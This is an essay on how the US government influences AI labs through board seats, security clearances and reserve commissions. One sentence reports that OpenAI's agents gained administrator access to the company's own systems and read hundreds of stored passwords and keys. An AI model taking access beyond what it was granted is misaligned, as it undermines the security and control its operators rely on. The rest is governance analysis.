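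Such an agreement requires the company to appoint outside directors, who must outnumber the owner's representatives on the board. They must be US citizens who qualify for a security clearance and have no previous ties to the company or its owner, and the Pentagon must approve them. The outside directors and cleared executives form a permanent committee that oversees the protection of classified information and export-controlled technology. The directors accept in writing that the government is relying on them to make the company comply with the agreement, and they must report attempts to get around it. Where this isn't enough, a stricter arrangement called a proxy agreement transfers nearly all of the owner's voting rights to approved Americans.

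Many of these directors have backgrounds like those of the people at the AI labs, but they serve on different terms. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, for example, chaired the board of BAE's American subsidiary.

| | Nakasone at OpenAI | Member of Anthropic's council | Outside director under a special security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses him | OpenAI | Anthropic | The company, with Pentagon approval |
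| Who can replace him | The OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic | The owner, but the Pentagon must approve the successor |
| What he can decide | One vote on the board; a share in the committee's power to halt a release | Nothing | One vote on the board; a share in control over security |
| Special duty to the government | None as a director | None as an adviser | To see that the company protects secrets and keeps the agreement |

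The outside directors' duty works because the Pentagon can enforce it. A company that breaks the agreement can lose the clearance its classified contracts depend on, so the directors complement a formal power. Their duty to the government is limited to protecting classified and export-controlled material, and they have no mandate to make the company develop what the Pentagon would like to buy. Even when the government has a say over who sits on a board, that secures only one of the functions it might want, protection from theft.

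The special security agreement is designed for foreign-owned companies, and the leading American labs are not foreign-owned. The government could ask for similar directors in return for classified contracts, or Congress could require them.

### A board vote that would cost money

Suppose OpenAI is about to sell a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. It expects the model to bring in $500 million in the first year. Officials ask the company to sell it only to customers they have vetted, which would reduce that to $200 million. This is a request, not an order, so OpenAI is free to refuse.

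OpenAI Group appears to have had nine voting directors in September 2026, so the request would need five votes. Nakasone supports it. He knows from his years in government how attackers have broken into such systems, but the details are secret, so he can tell his colleagues only that he finds the danger credible.

Whether the board can weigh the lost $300 million depends on whether it treats the request as a safety and security issue or a commercial one. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, so the company's founding documents forbid them from objecting that it cannot afford the restriction. They would instead debate how dangerous the model is, which Nakasone understands better than most of them. The Safety and Security Committee could also impose the restriction itself. If the board treats the request as a commercial matter, directors can consider the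 money, and Nakasone has to persuade four colleagues who may give it a lot of weight. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published how it interprets "safety and security". Outsiders therefore can't tell which rule the board would apply.

Officials might instead want OpenAI to keep the model off the market altogether, so that the NSA can exploit the flaws it finds before anyone repairs them. The mission refers to all of humanity, including the people whose power stations would remain open to attack. Nakasone might reply that American intelligence keeps the world safer on the whole. But a colleague could reasonably tell him that the mission rules the request out, and he might agree. The rule that strengthened his position on the first request could then oblige him to vote against his old agency.

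Finally, suppose he has no view of his own about the danger and supports the first request because a friend at the NSA phoned and asked him to. He has breached his duty, but the minutes would record the same vote and probably the same speech, so nobody outside could tell the two cases apart. Any outsider judging such ties has this difficulty, including people who are sure the ties are harmless.

### Why labs appoint former officials

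The simplest explanation for Nakasone's appointment is OpenAI's own, that it wanted someone who understands foreign hackers. Few people are better qualified, and labs do have secrets that spies want. But the 2026 Hugging Face incident suggests that a part-time director can do only a limited amount for security. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own systems and read hundreds of its stored passwords and keys. Security might have been worse without Nakasone, so the incident is weaker evidence about his own abilities.

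Others think that the labs want government business. In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), American University professor Gwanhoo Lee said that hiring Driscoll continued OpenAI's practice of recruiting significant officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* also interpreted Anthropic's council as a bid for a secure place in the defense market. The companies' descriptions of the jobs fit this view well. Anthropic asked its council to look for government applications, and OpenAI wants Driscoll to explain to its staff what national-security institutions need. The evidence is weaker in Nakasone's case. OpenAI announced a partnership with the defense company Anduril some months after he joined,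 but the lobbying ban was in force at the time, and the timing alone does not show that he was involved.

Appointments like these can also reassure people, including senators who know nothing about AI but recognize the rank of four-star general. In June 2024, weeks after its safety leaders had resigned, OpenAI had good reason to want a respected name like Nakasone on its new committee. His presence would be valuable to the company even if he never changed a decision, which makes it a poor substitute for government control. It could even do harm if officials relaxed because they assumed he would have warned them.

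Edward Snowden took Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board as proof that the company had sided with the surveillance state. Snowden is a former NSA contractor who leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance in 2013 and has lived in Russia since. The day after the announcement, he wrote "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). He said there was only one possible reason to put an NSA director on a board, and called the choice a deliberate betrayal of the rights of everyone on Earth. The worry is understandable, because people tell ChatGPT things they would not put in an email, and Nakasone had led an agency that collects private communications on an enormous scale.

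Snowden was wrong that there could be only one reason for the appointment, since there are at least three others, all more ordinary. The NSA also did not need a board member to obtain data, because it could compel a company to provide it. Two months before the appointment, Congress had renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the agency require American communications companies to hand over messages of foreigners abroad. The renewal also widened the range of companies covered, in wording broad enough that it may well have included ChatGPT. A appointment announced in a press release would also have been a strange way to set up a secret channel.

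These replies don't rule out a weaker form of the objection. A company facing surveillance demands can fight an order in court, interpret it narrowly, design its products to hold less data, or simply comply. A board that includes a former NSA director may be more inclined to comply, even if no one passes on an instruction or breaks a duty. No public evidence shows that this has happened at OpenAI. But surveillance orders must usually be kept secret, so outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence if it existed.

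## Security clearances for AI lab staff

Nakasone could tell his fellow OpenAI directors more of what he knows about foreign hackers if they held security clearances. The government has more control over clearances than over board seats, because it grants clearances and can revoke them. Labs want clearances because their engineers can't work on a classified military network without them.

### How a person and a company get cleared

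An agency, or a company with classified work, has to sponsor anyone applying for a clearance by confirming that the job requires access to classified information. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire on topics including relatives abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview people who know the applicant. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological evaluation, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

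Officials called adjudicators then decide whether to grant the clearance. They may approve someone only if access is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubts count against the applicant. A researcher who has never broken a law can fail because close relatives live in a hostile country.

Before seeing any classified information, a new clearance holder signs a nondisclosure agreement that normally lasts for life, even if the clearance ends. The holder must also have a work-related reason, called a "need to know", to see each piece of information, and whoever controls the information judges whether the reason is good enough. An engineer who maintains a model on an Army network could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and never learn what the NSA knows about Chinese labs.

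The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders about every five years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to anything new. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that the main system covers about 984,000 people in industry. Clearance holders must also report foreign travel and many foreign contacts. The government learns a lot about engineers from these checks and reports, but very little about the models they are building.

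The company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its staff can do classified work for it. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must sign a security agreement with the Pentagon, which checks for foreign ownership. The executive in charge and the main security officers must also obtain personal clearances. A company that wants to keep classified information on its own premises also needs approved rooms and computers. These are expensive. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026), which supervises the classification system, described a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities use a service provider's systems instead. If a company loses its facility clearance, its employees can no longer do classified work for it.

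### The wait and the citizenship rule

Pentagon officials presented new average waiting times for people in industry in 2026, which ClearanceJobs published.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Older official figures show shorter clearance times partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO, Congress's auditing office, has also found errors in the government's data on these times, so small changes from one quarter to the next mean little.

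The Pentagon's clearance agency is trying to use AI to make minor decisions and pass the results to a human, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. But even if the investigation were instant, a Top Secret clearance would still take almost five months on average, because the decision takes longer than the investigation. Interim clearances let some people start earlier. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates from incomplete data that about 80% of workers vetted by the government can start before the final decision, although many of those jobs don't require access to classified information.

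Only US citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases the government gives a foreigner with unusual skills limited access for a particular contract, but not to Top Secret material. This seriously restricts AI labs. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them have since become citizens, and others are Americans who studied abroad, so the rule must exclude a smaller share. The labs don't publish their own figures.

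There is no public count of lab employees who hold clearances. OpenAI's description of its Pentagon agreement mentions cleared engineers and researchers but gives no number. The best comparison may be the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, which sells to the government and had fewer than 10 cleared employees in April 2025. A lab that runs models on classified networks probably needs more, but they could still be a tiny part of its staff.

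### What the government gets, and what the lab gets

A clearance lets the government talk frankly with someone at the lab. If the NSA learns that foreign spies have broken into one of a lab's software suppliers, it can give an uncleared security chief only a vague warning, which he may ignore because he receives many of those. If he has a clearance, the NSA can tell him which supplier was breached and how it knows. He can then drop the supplier, but he has to keep the secret, so he can't tell most of his colleagues why.

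A cleared engineer still works for the lab, not the government, and owes the lab confidentiality. He must report security problems and his own foreign contacts, but his clearance doesn't oblige him to describe the lab's unreleased models to the government.

Clearances let a lab watch how the government uses its product. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents cleared staff as one of the safeguards in the company's late-February deal with the Pentagon. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes," with limits on surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. OpenAI delivers the models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses). Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government's users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop." In a March 2 update,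 the company added that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

This arrangement is better for OpenAI than taking the customer's word. A cleared researcher who notices a forbidden use can tell cleared managers, and OpenAI says it could end the contract over a violation. But "in the loop" might mean that researchers approve each new use, or only that they repair a classifier after it fails. The clauses OpenAI published cover what the Pentagon may do with the models and don't mention the cleared staff, so outsiders can't tell whether these employees have a contractual right to see anything in particular.

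Lab staff with clearances are also subject to need-to-know rules, so the Pentagon can largely decide which operations they learn about. A researcher who sees something troubling may take it to the Pentagon's inspector general or the appropriate committees of Congress, but not to a journalist or an uncleared OpenAI director.

The Pentagon also controls the clearances of the people who are supposed to check on it. OpenAI's technical safeguards only partly avoid this problem, because someone with a clearance presumably has to enter the classified system to maintain them.

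### Taking a clearance away

The leading case on withdrawing clearances is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a laborer at a nuclear submarine base in Washington state, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance in 1983. The Navy cited his convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, his failure to disclose two earlier convictions, and the past drinking problems he had admitted to. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it had judged Egan correctly. Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance", and that people with expertise in protecting secrets should be the ones to predict who might betray them.

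The Court in *Egan* was deciding what Congress had allowed one board to do, but it also discussed the president's constitutional powers. Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that officials and scholars have since used that discussion to claim far more than the case decided. Lower courts have often read *Egan* broadly too. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the federal appeals court that covers California, where most of the leading labs are based, rejected a contractor employee's suit over her revoked clearance.

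In a more recent case, decided in April 2026, the appeals court in Chicago used a different legal theory but still ruled against the employee, a former Homeland Security worker who said officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for discrimination complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges treated *Egan* as a limit on what courts may review rather than on their power to hear such cases.

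Contractor employees normally receive written reasons and can ask for a hearing inside the government. A president can try to bypass this process. On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and had refused to support Trump's claim that the 2020 election was stolen. Krebs by then worked for SentinelOne, and the White House memorandum, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, also told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne" pending a review. It accused no other SentinelOne employee of anything and set no deadline for the review.

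SentinelOne promised to cooperate in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) and said it expected no material effect on its business because so few of its people had clearances. Krebs resigned a week later. In a farewell note quoted by SecurityWeek, he wrote that the decision was his alone and that "This is my fight, not the company's." Reuters reported in *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) that other companies mostly kept quiet.

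How much the clearances contributed to this is unclear. The same memorandum ordered an investigation of Krebs's years in government, which would have been reason enough for him to leave and for competitors to stay silent. Still, the president publicly pressured a company over one employee, the government gave up almost nothing to do it, and the employee left within days. A lab that depends on cleared engineers for a large contract would have more to lose than SentinelOne did.

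Other people and firms whose clearances Trump targeted have sued, and they have mostly won so far. Trump also withdrew the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, in an order that named 14 other people. Zaid sued in May 2025. On December 23 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the revocation, finding that the government had denied him the usual process and had not meaningfully disputed that it did so because of his clients. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* notes that the injunction protects only Zaid. The government agreed to restore his clearance while it appealed, but Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the government left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke it again.

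Four law firms won similar cases. Trump had ordered agencies to strip their lawyers of clearances and exclude them from government contracts and buildings (Morgan 2026, *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*). In one of the four rulings, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) wrote that no president had ever issued orders like these. The appeals court in Washington heard the government's appeals on May 14, 2026. Judge Neomi Rao asked whether precedent left the court any room to rule on the clearance provisions, which one lawyer who followed the argument thought were among the government's best chances of saving part of the orders. The appeals were still undecided when Bloomberg Government published *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*.

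The disputes continued in August, when Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said he would sue to recover his clearance, according to the Associated Press article *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance* (2026).

These cases would help a lab employee only if the retaliation were as open as it was against Zaid, and even he waited about seven months for an injunction. Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher objects to a military use of a model, and security officials later find a problem with her foreign contacts. She could ask for an internal hearing, but under *Egan* a court would be very unlikely to question the officials' judgment. Outsiders might never know whether her objection influenced the finding.

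If the government suspended the clearances of all of OpenAI's engineers, it would lose their help with models it relies on. It would lose much less by suspending one inconvenient researcher's clearance, so that threat is more believable.

### Proposals to vet more people

Several groups want the government to vet more AI experts, for different reasons. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is concerned with emergencies such as a stolen model or an AI agent spreading across networks. Its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* argues that most of the people who could help are outside government, and that the quickest ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months. It adds that rules on past drug use deter some candidates, especially in Silicon Valley, and that conflict-of-interest rules deter people who own shares in AI companies.

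LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, whose members would get their clearances in advance, train together and join the government for short periods in a crisis. LawAI also recommends more interim clearances and more flexible treatment of past drug use. The reserve would avoid clearance delays for its members, but foreigners would still be ineligible for work that requires a clearance. LawAI warns that labs might resist lending their experts in a crisis because they would need them too.

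In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND consider vetting as a defense against theft. They compare four ways of making labs more secure. The most voluntary includes wider access for labs to the government's personnel vetting, shared intelligence, and government teams that test a lab's defenses by attacking them. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach low on security because each company could choose what to adopt. They rate legally binding standards, backed by inspections and the power to suspend a company's operations, high on security but expect them to burden industry heavily. On this assessment, better vetting is useful but does not replace formal control.

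Just Security's proposal covers people who are excluded by clearances. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the department lifted it on June 30. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at all US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Yet a week before the directive, a presidential memorandum had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by vetting their staff.

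A Just Security article proposes that labs adapt the technology control plans that defense and chip companies already use. Under such a plan, a company decides who may see which technology, checks those people and keeps records of what they do. For most employees, a lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also face questions about their foreign contacts, travel and finances. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the strictest checks. Nationality alone would not exclude anyone from most work, although Chinese nationals might still need individual export licenses for some roles and could not do certain weapons-related tests.

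California law hinders thorough private checks. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, the applicant can generally ask for a copy of the report, which is a problem when the report concerns suspected espionage. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. That might work well, but it would give officials quiet influence over whom a lab employs. A lab that hired someone against an unexplained government warning would look reckless if anything went wrong, so it would probably treat the recommendation as an order.

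### A team of 100

A citizens-only rule for clearances could divide a lab. Suppose 100 people work on a new model, half of them are US citizens, and 20 of those citizens don't want a clearance or can't get one. At most 30 of the 100 would then have clearances.

| Work | People | US citizens | People who get clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the model's weights | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | 30 | 15 | 9 |
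| Other engineering | 60 | 28 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 30 |

If the NSA discovers that spies have compromised the software that stores a lab's model weights, it can brief the five cleared employees who handle the weights. They can replace the software without telling their five uncleared colleagues why. The secrecy rule causes some friction, but the government still gets the software replaced.

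The rule does more harm if the model begins to make strange errors in a classified deployment. The nine cleared testers can investigate, provided the Pentagon accepts that they need to know. But the person who best understands this kind of error might be a Canadian, one of the 15 foreign testers. A cleared colleague can try to reproduce the error with unclassified documents and show her the result, but she can't help if the error appears only with classified ones.

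The wait for clearances makes this worse. If all 30 had applied for Top Secret on January 1 and waited the average time, they would have received their clearances around the start of September, by which time the lab might have replaced the model.

Under Just Security's approach, the lab could vet all 100 people, with light checks for the 60 engineers who do other work, closer checks for the 30 testers, and the strictest checks for the 10 who handle the weights. Foreigners who passed could keep working on the model, subject to export licenses. They still couldn't read the NSA's warning or the secret documents.

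### Which functions of control a clearance serves

A government might want six things from a lab, and clearances help most with protection from theft, because they let officials give specific warnings to people who can act on them. They also help the government use a model, since someone who understands the model must be able to work inside the classified system. The lab usually wants to cooperate on both anyway.

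Clearances are less useful for helping the government find out what a lab has built. Cleared employees can take part in classified tests and discuss the results, but the lab decides whether to submit a model and can limit what the testers see. Clearances also give the government no say over which customers get the model or what the lab builds next.

An official who wanted to stop a lab from releasing a model could threaten to revoke its employees' clearances. The lab could release the model anyway and accept the damage to its classified work, which might bring in only a small part of its revenue. If so, the threat would matter less to the lab's executives than to the few employees who would lose their access.

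## Technology executives commissioned into the Army Reserve

Since June 2025 the Army Reserve has commissioned seven technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a part-time unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. They have kept their civilian careers. This tie looks more like state control than a board seat or a clearance does, because the executive swears an oath and wears a uniform. The government can also give an officer orders, whereas revoking an engineer's clearance only shuts the engineer out.

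### The seven officers

The idea came partly from one of the recruits, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir. Defense Department officials suggested it to the armed services about 18 months before the launch, and the Army volunteered to try it (Defense One, *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do*, 2025). Sankar told USA Today that he had offered to join at around that time and had personally recruited the other three (Mayes-Osterman, *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*, 2025). The Army did not hold an open competition for the first places, though anyone can now apply.

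The first four executives took their oaths on June 13, 2025. Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, swore in three more on June 10, 2026, less than five months before he joined OpenAI.

| Officer | Job when commissioned | Latest known job | Does the employer train general-purpose AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Same | No |
| Andrew Bosworth | Chief technology officer, Meta | Same | Yes |
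| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Founder, Warp Sciences | No |
| Bob McGrew | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly OpenAI's research chief | Founder, Arda Industries | No |
| Dane Knecht | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | Same | No |
| Sam Pullara | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | Same | No |
| Serkan Piantino | Formerly at Reddit and Facebook AI Research | The Army named no current employer | Unknown |

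At most one of the seven, Bosworth, still works at a frontier lab, and none does if the term covers only the leading companies. Bosworth was still Meta's technology chief in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple’s AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation* (2026). Meta released the model Muse Spark 1.1 in July, but Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* described the company as playing catch-up.

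Weil left OpenAI in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026). His new company is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry and will train its own models on data from its experiments (Stanciuc, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*, 2026). McGrew's company makes AI software that plans factory assembly lines. Its first customer was the defense manufacturer Anduril (Dina, *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*, 2026).

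None of the seven came from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI had one serving executive in the unit, Weil, for ten months. He remained an Army officer after leaving OpenAI, but the Army no longer had a link to the lab through him.

### Hours, training and pay

The Army first said that the executives would serve one weekend a month and two full weeks a year, like other reservists, or about 38 days. A year later, an Army spokesman said the minimum was 112 hours a year, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). That is 14 eight-hour days, or about 5% of a 2,080-hour working year. If all seven served only the minimum, they would work a combined 784 hours a year, less than two-fifths of one full-time job. They can do some of the work remotely.

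The executives are formally Individual Mobilization Augmentees, reservists who don't belong to a local unit and are meant to help the Army expand quickly in a war. The 2026 recruits signed eight-year contracts. They must pass yearly fitness tests and qualify with weapons, but the Army let them take a partly online version of its six-week course for new officers. Reports differ on how long the first group trained, ranging from two weeks to four.

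Reserve pay for a new lieutenant colonel is roughly $10,000 a year, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Sankar promised to give his to an Army charity. According to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* (2026), he holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million. If Palantir's share price rose by 1%, he would gain about $2 million, or 200 years of Reserve pay, so threatening to withhold that pay gives the Army no leverage over people like him.

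The rank of lieutenant colonel may be worth more to the executives than to the Army. Career officers normally need about 17 years to reach it, but it is often the lowest rank in the room at the Pentagon, so the executives can give advice but very few orders.

### What the oath and military law require

Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and to faithfully carry out the duties of their office. Unlike enlisted soldiers, they don't swear to obey orders. Their duty to obey comes from military law, which makes disobeying a lawful order a crime. Military law covers retired career officers such as Nakasone all the time, but it covers reservists mainly while they are on duty, which for these executives may be only 14 days a year.

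In a national emergency, the president can call reservists to full-time service for up to two years, and for longer in a war that Congress has declared. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, has described the executives as "deployable assets" who might come under fire.

These powers give the Army authority over seven people, but not over the companies that employ them. If a general ordered Bosworth, on one of his duty days, to make Meta delay a new model for three months, Bosworth could refuse, for the same reason that Nakasone could refuse an order on how to vote at OpenAI. If he tried to obey, Meta's chief executive could immediately overrule him. Bosworth's oath binds only him, so his joining the Reserve doesn't take away Meta's right to refuse.

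The Army could also call Bosworth up for a year. It would then have his full attention, but Meta would appoint someone else to run its technology. Meta's only obligation to the government would be to take him back afterwards, because federal law protects reservists' jobs.

The precedent usually cited for Detachment 201 is William Knudsen, the former General Motors president whom the Army made a lieutenant general in 1942. Knudsen had resigned from the company in 1940 to help organize war production, so he worked only for the government when the Army commissioned him. His rank gave the Army no command over General Motors, and the federal government ended civilian car production in early 1942 by issuing an order to the industry.

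### What the first four worked on

A few weeks after the ceremony, the Army had no projects ready for the executives, and an official could not tell reporters what they would work on or who would supervise them, according to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025). Army spokesman Steve Warren had suggested that they would help the Army think about its use of AI. But Sankar soon said that his own work would concern recruitment and talent and have little to do with technology or AI.

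A year later, the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) listed four areas that the first group had influenced: data analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own arsenals and factories, strategies for autonomous systems, and defenses against drones. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), Miller said that the officers had helped the Army send software developers to combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division, look for ways to speed up munitions production, and adapt ideas from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots.

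This work is useful if the Army describes it accurately, but nobody outside the Army has assessed it, and the Army has not said which officer did what. The Next Web quotes a more modest official description, "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions." None of the listed work concerns what a frontier lab builds, when it releases a model or how it protects one.

### The dispute over recusal

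In June 2025 Military.com reported that the four executives would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon. Warren answered such concerns by saying that they would make no purchasing decisions and were not senior leaders. He left it to the Army's lawyers to determine what counted as a conflict of interest. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com strongly supported putting technical experts in uniform, but nearly all of them criticized how the Army had introduced the idea. The timing was awkward because OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony, and Meta had just announced a deal with Anduril to pursue military work.

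On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a campaign group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the appointments. MeriTalk reported that the group feared the officers would use their positions or nonpublic information to help their employers. The group compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox." No investigation or finding has become public. A new inspector general, Platte Moring, took over on December 22, 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General.

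The group relied on section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code. A government officer breaks this law if he takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects his own finances or those of his spouse or outside employer. Warren's answer was incomplete because taking part includes giving advice. An executive can break the law by recommending a contract, even if he never signs one. The penalties can be criminal as well as civil, as the legal group Democracy Forward (2026) noted in a letter about an unrelated case.

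The Army gradually explained its rules. Sankar said in July 2025 that lawyers decided what he could work on, and he called recruitment "a safe space for me." Mayes-Osterman said that military lawyers can order officers to sell shares. Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired Army lawyer who had advised the Army's inspector general, still saw "blatant conflicts of interest."

In June 2026 another spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, told DefenseScoop that the officers must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. Each officer files a confidential financial disclosure and takes ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task. The law also bars the officers from choosing suppliers, Howard said. The three newest members had no projects yet because lawyers were still reading their disclosure forms.

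Howard did not necessarily contradict the Military.com report, because the executives have two jobs. Section 208 governs what Sankar does as an Army officer, but on his civilian days he can still help Palantir sell software to the Pentagon. A related law limits when government officers can represent outside companies to the government, but for a part-time officer who serves no more than 60 days a year, it covers only specific matters he has worked on in his government role. Even the 38 days in the Army's original plan would be well under that limit.

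Outsiders can't check how well the system works, because the disclosures are confidential and the Army publishes no list of tasks. The officers' business interests also change. In June 2026 the Army still described McGrew as an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab, although he had founded Arda the year before. There is no sign that he did anything improper. But if he had been among the officers advising on munitions production, the lawyers would have needed to know that his new company sold software to a weapons manufacturer.

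### Why recusal prevents control

Strict recusal also prevents the general who wants Meta to delay its model from using Bosworth as a go-between instead of giving him an order. Because the delay would cost Meta money, Bosworth can't work on the matter as an Army officer, whether by negotiating with his colleagues for the Army or by advising the general on how they would react. An agency can waive section 208 if it considers the financial interest too small to affect the officer's judgment, but that would be hard to argue for a senior executive with a large holding in the company. The general may still phone Bosworth at Meta and ask him, as a civilian, for a delay, just as he could have before Bosworth was commissioned.

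Nearly everything a government wants from a lab affects the lab's costs or revenue, including early access to a model, new terms of use, tighter security and a shorter list of customers. This creates a conflict of interest for an officer who works at the lab, so he is freest to help the Army with work that has little to do with his job there. The Army recruited Sankar, one of the best-known executives in military software, and put him to work on personnel. Miller confirmed in January 2026 that Sankar could not deal with any AI program in his Reserve role.

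Section 208 is weaker against general advice, because it covers contracts, investigations and rules aimed at a single industry, but not broad policy that affects a large and varied group. An executive could probably recommend that the Army buy more commercial products of every kind, even though his employer would benefit. That leaves companies some room to influence the Army. The Army gains little influence over the labs in return, because any request specific enough to direct a lab would also require the lab's executive to recuse himself.

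Weil's case comes closest to a real test. He was still at OpenAI in late February 2026, when the company agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. If the Army followed its own rules, he had no part in that agreement on the government's side. The Pentagon got the models through a contract, which it could have signed even if Weil had never joined the Reserve.

### Influence outside official tasks

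A supporter of these ties could reply that focusing on recusal is too legalistic, because recusal restricts an officer's official work and much influence happens elsewhere. Warren said that part of the purpose was "getting them on the inside" and that the Army wanted the executives "invested." A technology chief who has spent weekends with soldiers may return to his company more willing to argue for military work. No ethics rule forbids that, provided he isn't acting for the Army or passing on confidential information. In an emergency, a general would already know him and might get an honest answer from him within the hour.

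The reply is correct about the law, and some influence of this kind seems likely. Military.com expected the officers to gain regular contact with senior Army leaders, and Miller said that soldiers respond differently to an adviser in uniform. Wearing the uniform could well change how an executive responds to soldiers, too.

Still, the executives who joined were already friendly to the military. Palantir had hundreds of millions of dollars in Pentagon contracts, and Meta was opening its Llama models to military use around the time Bosworth joined. The companies' later cooperation is little evidence of what a commission would achieve at a lab that objected. No one has reported an executive returning from duty and persuading a reluctant company to cooperate.

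An executive's loyalty to the Army also stops influencing his company once he leaves it. Weil left OpenAI in April 2026, so even if he had come to feel strongly about the Army's needs, he was no longer there to raise them with colleagues. An executive who stays spends about 95% of his working time on his civilian job and probably has far more money at stake there. He may be sincere in both roles, but if the Army's interests conflict with his company's, the company has the stronger hold on him.

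Access also benefits the companies. Shannon French, who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy, told Mayes-Osterman that the new appointments owed more to hype from AI companies than to the military's needs. That judgment may be too harsh, given how badly the military wants technical expertise. But an executive can also use the position to explain his company's products to generals, and he has a much larger financial reason to do that than to explain the Army's needs to his company.

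### The Navy's plan to recruit founders

The Navy announced a similar program, the Navy Innovation Unit, in June 2026. It will start with 15 existing reservists who work at leading Silicon Valley companies and 10 newcomers, according to *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026). About 300 people applied for the 10 places. The newcomers will be lieutenant commanders or commanders, and a commander is equal in rank to an Army lieutenant colonel. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary in charge of Navy personnel, said the Navy wanted founders and chief executives and would let them "go run wild within our systems."

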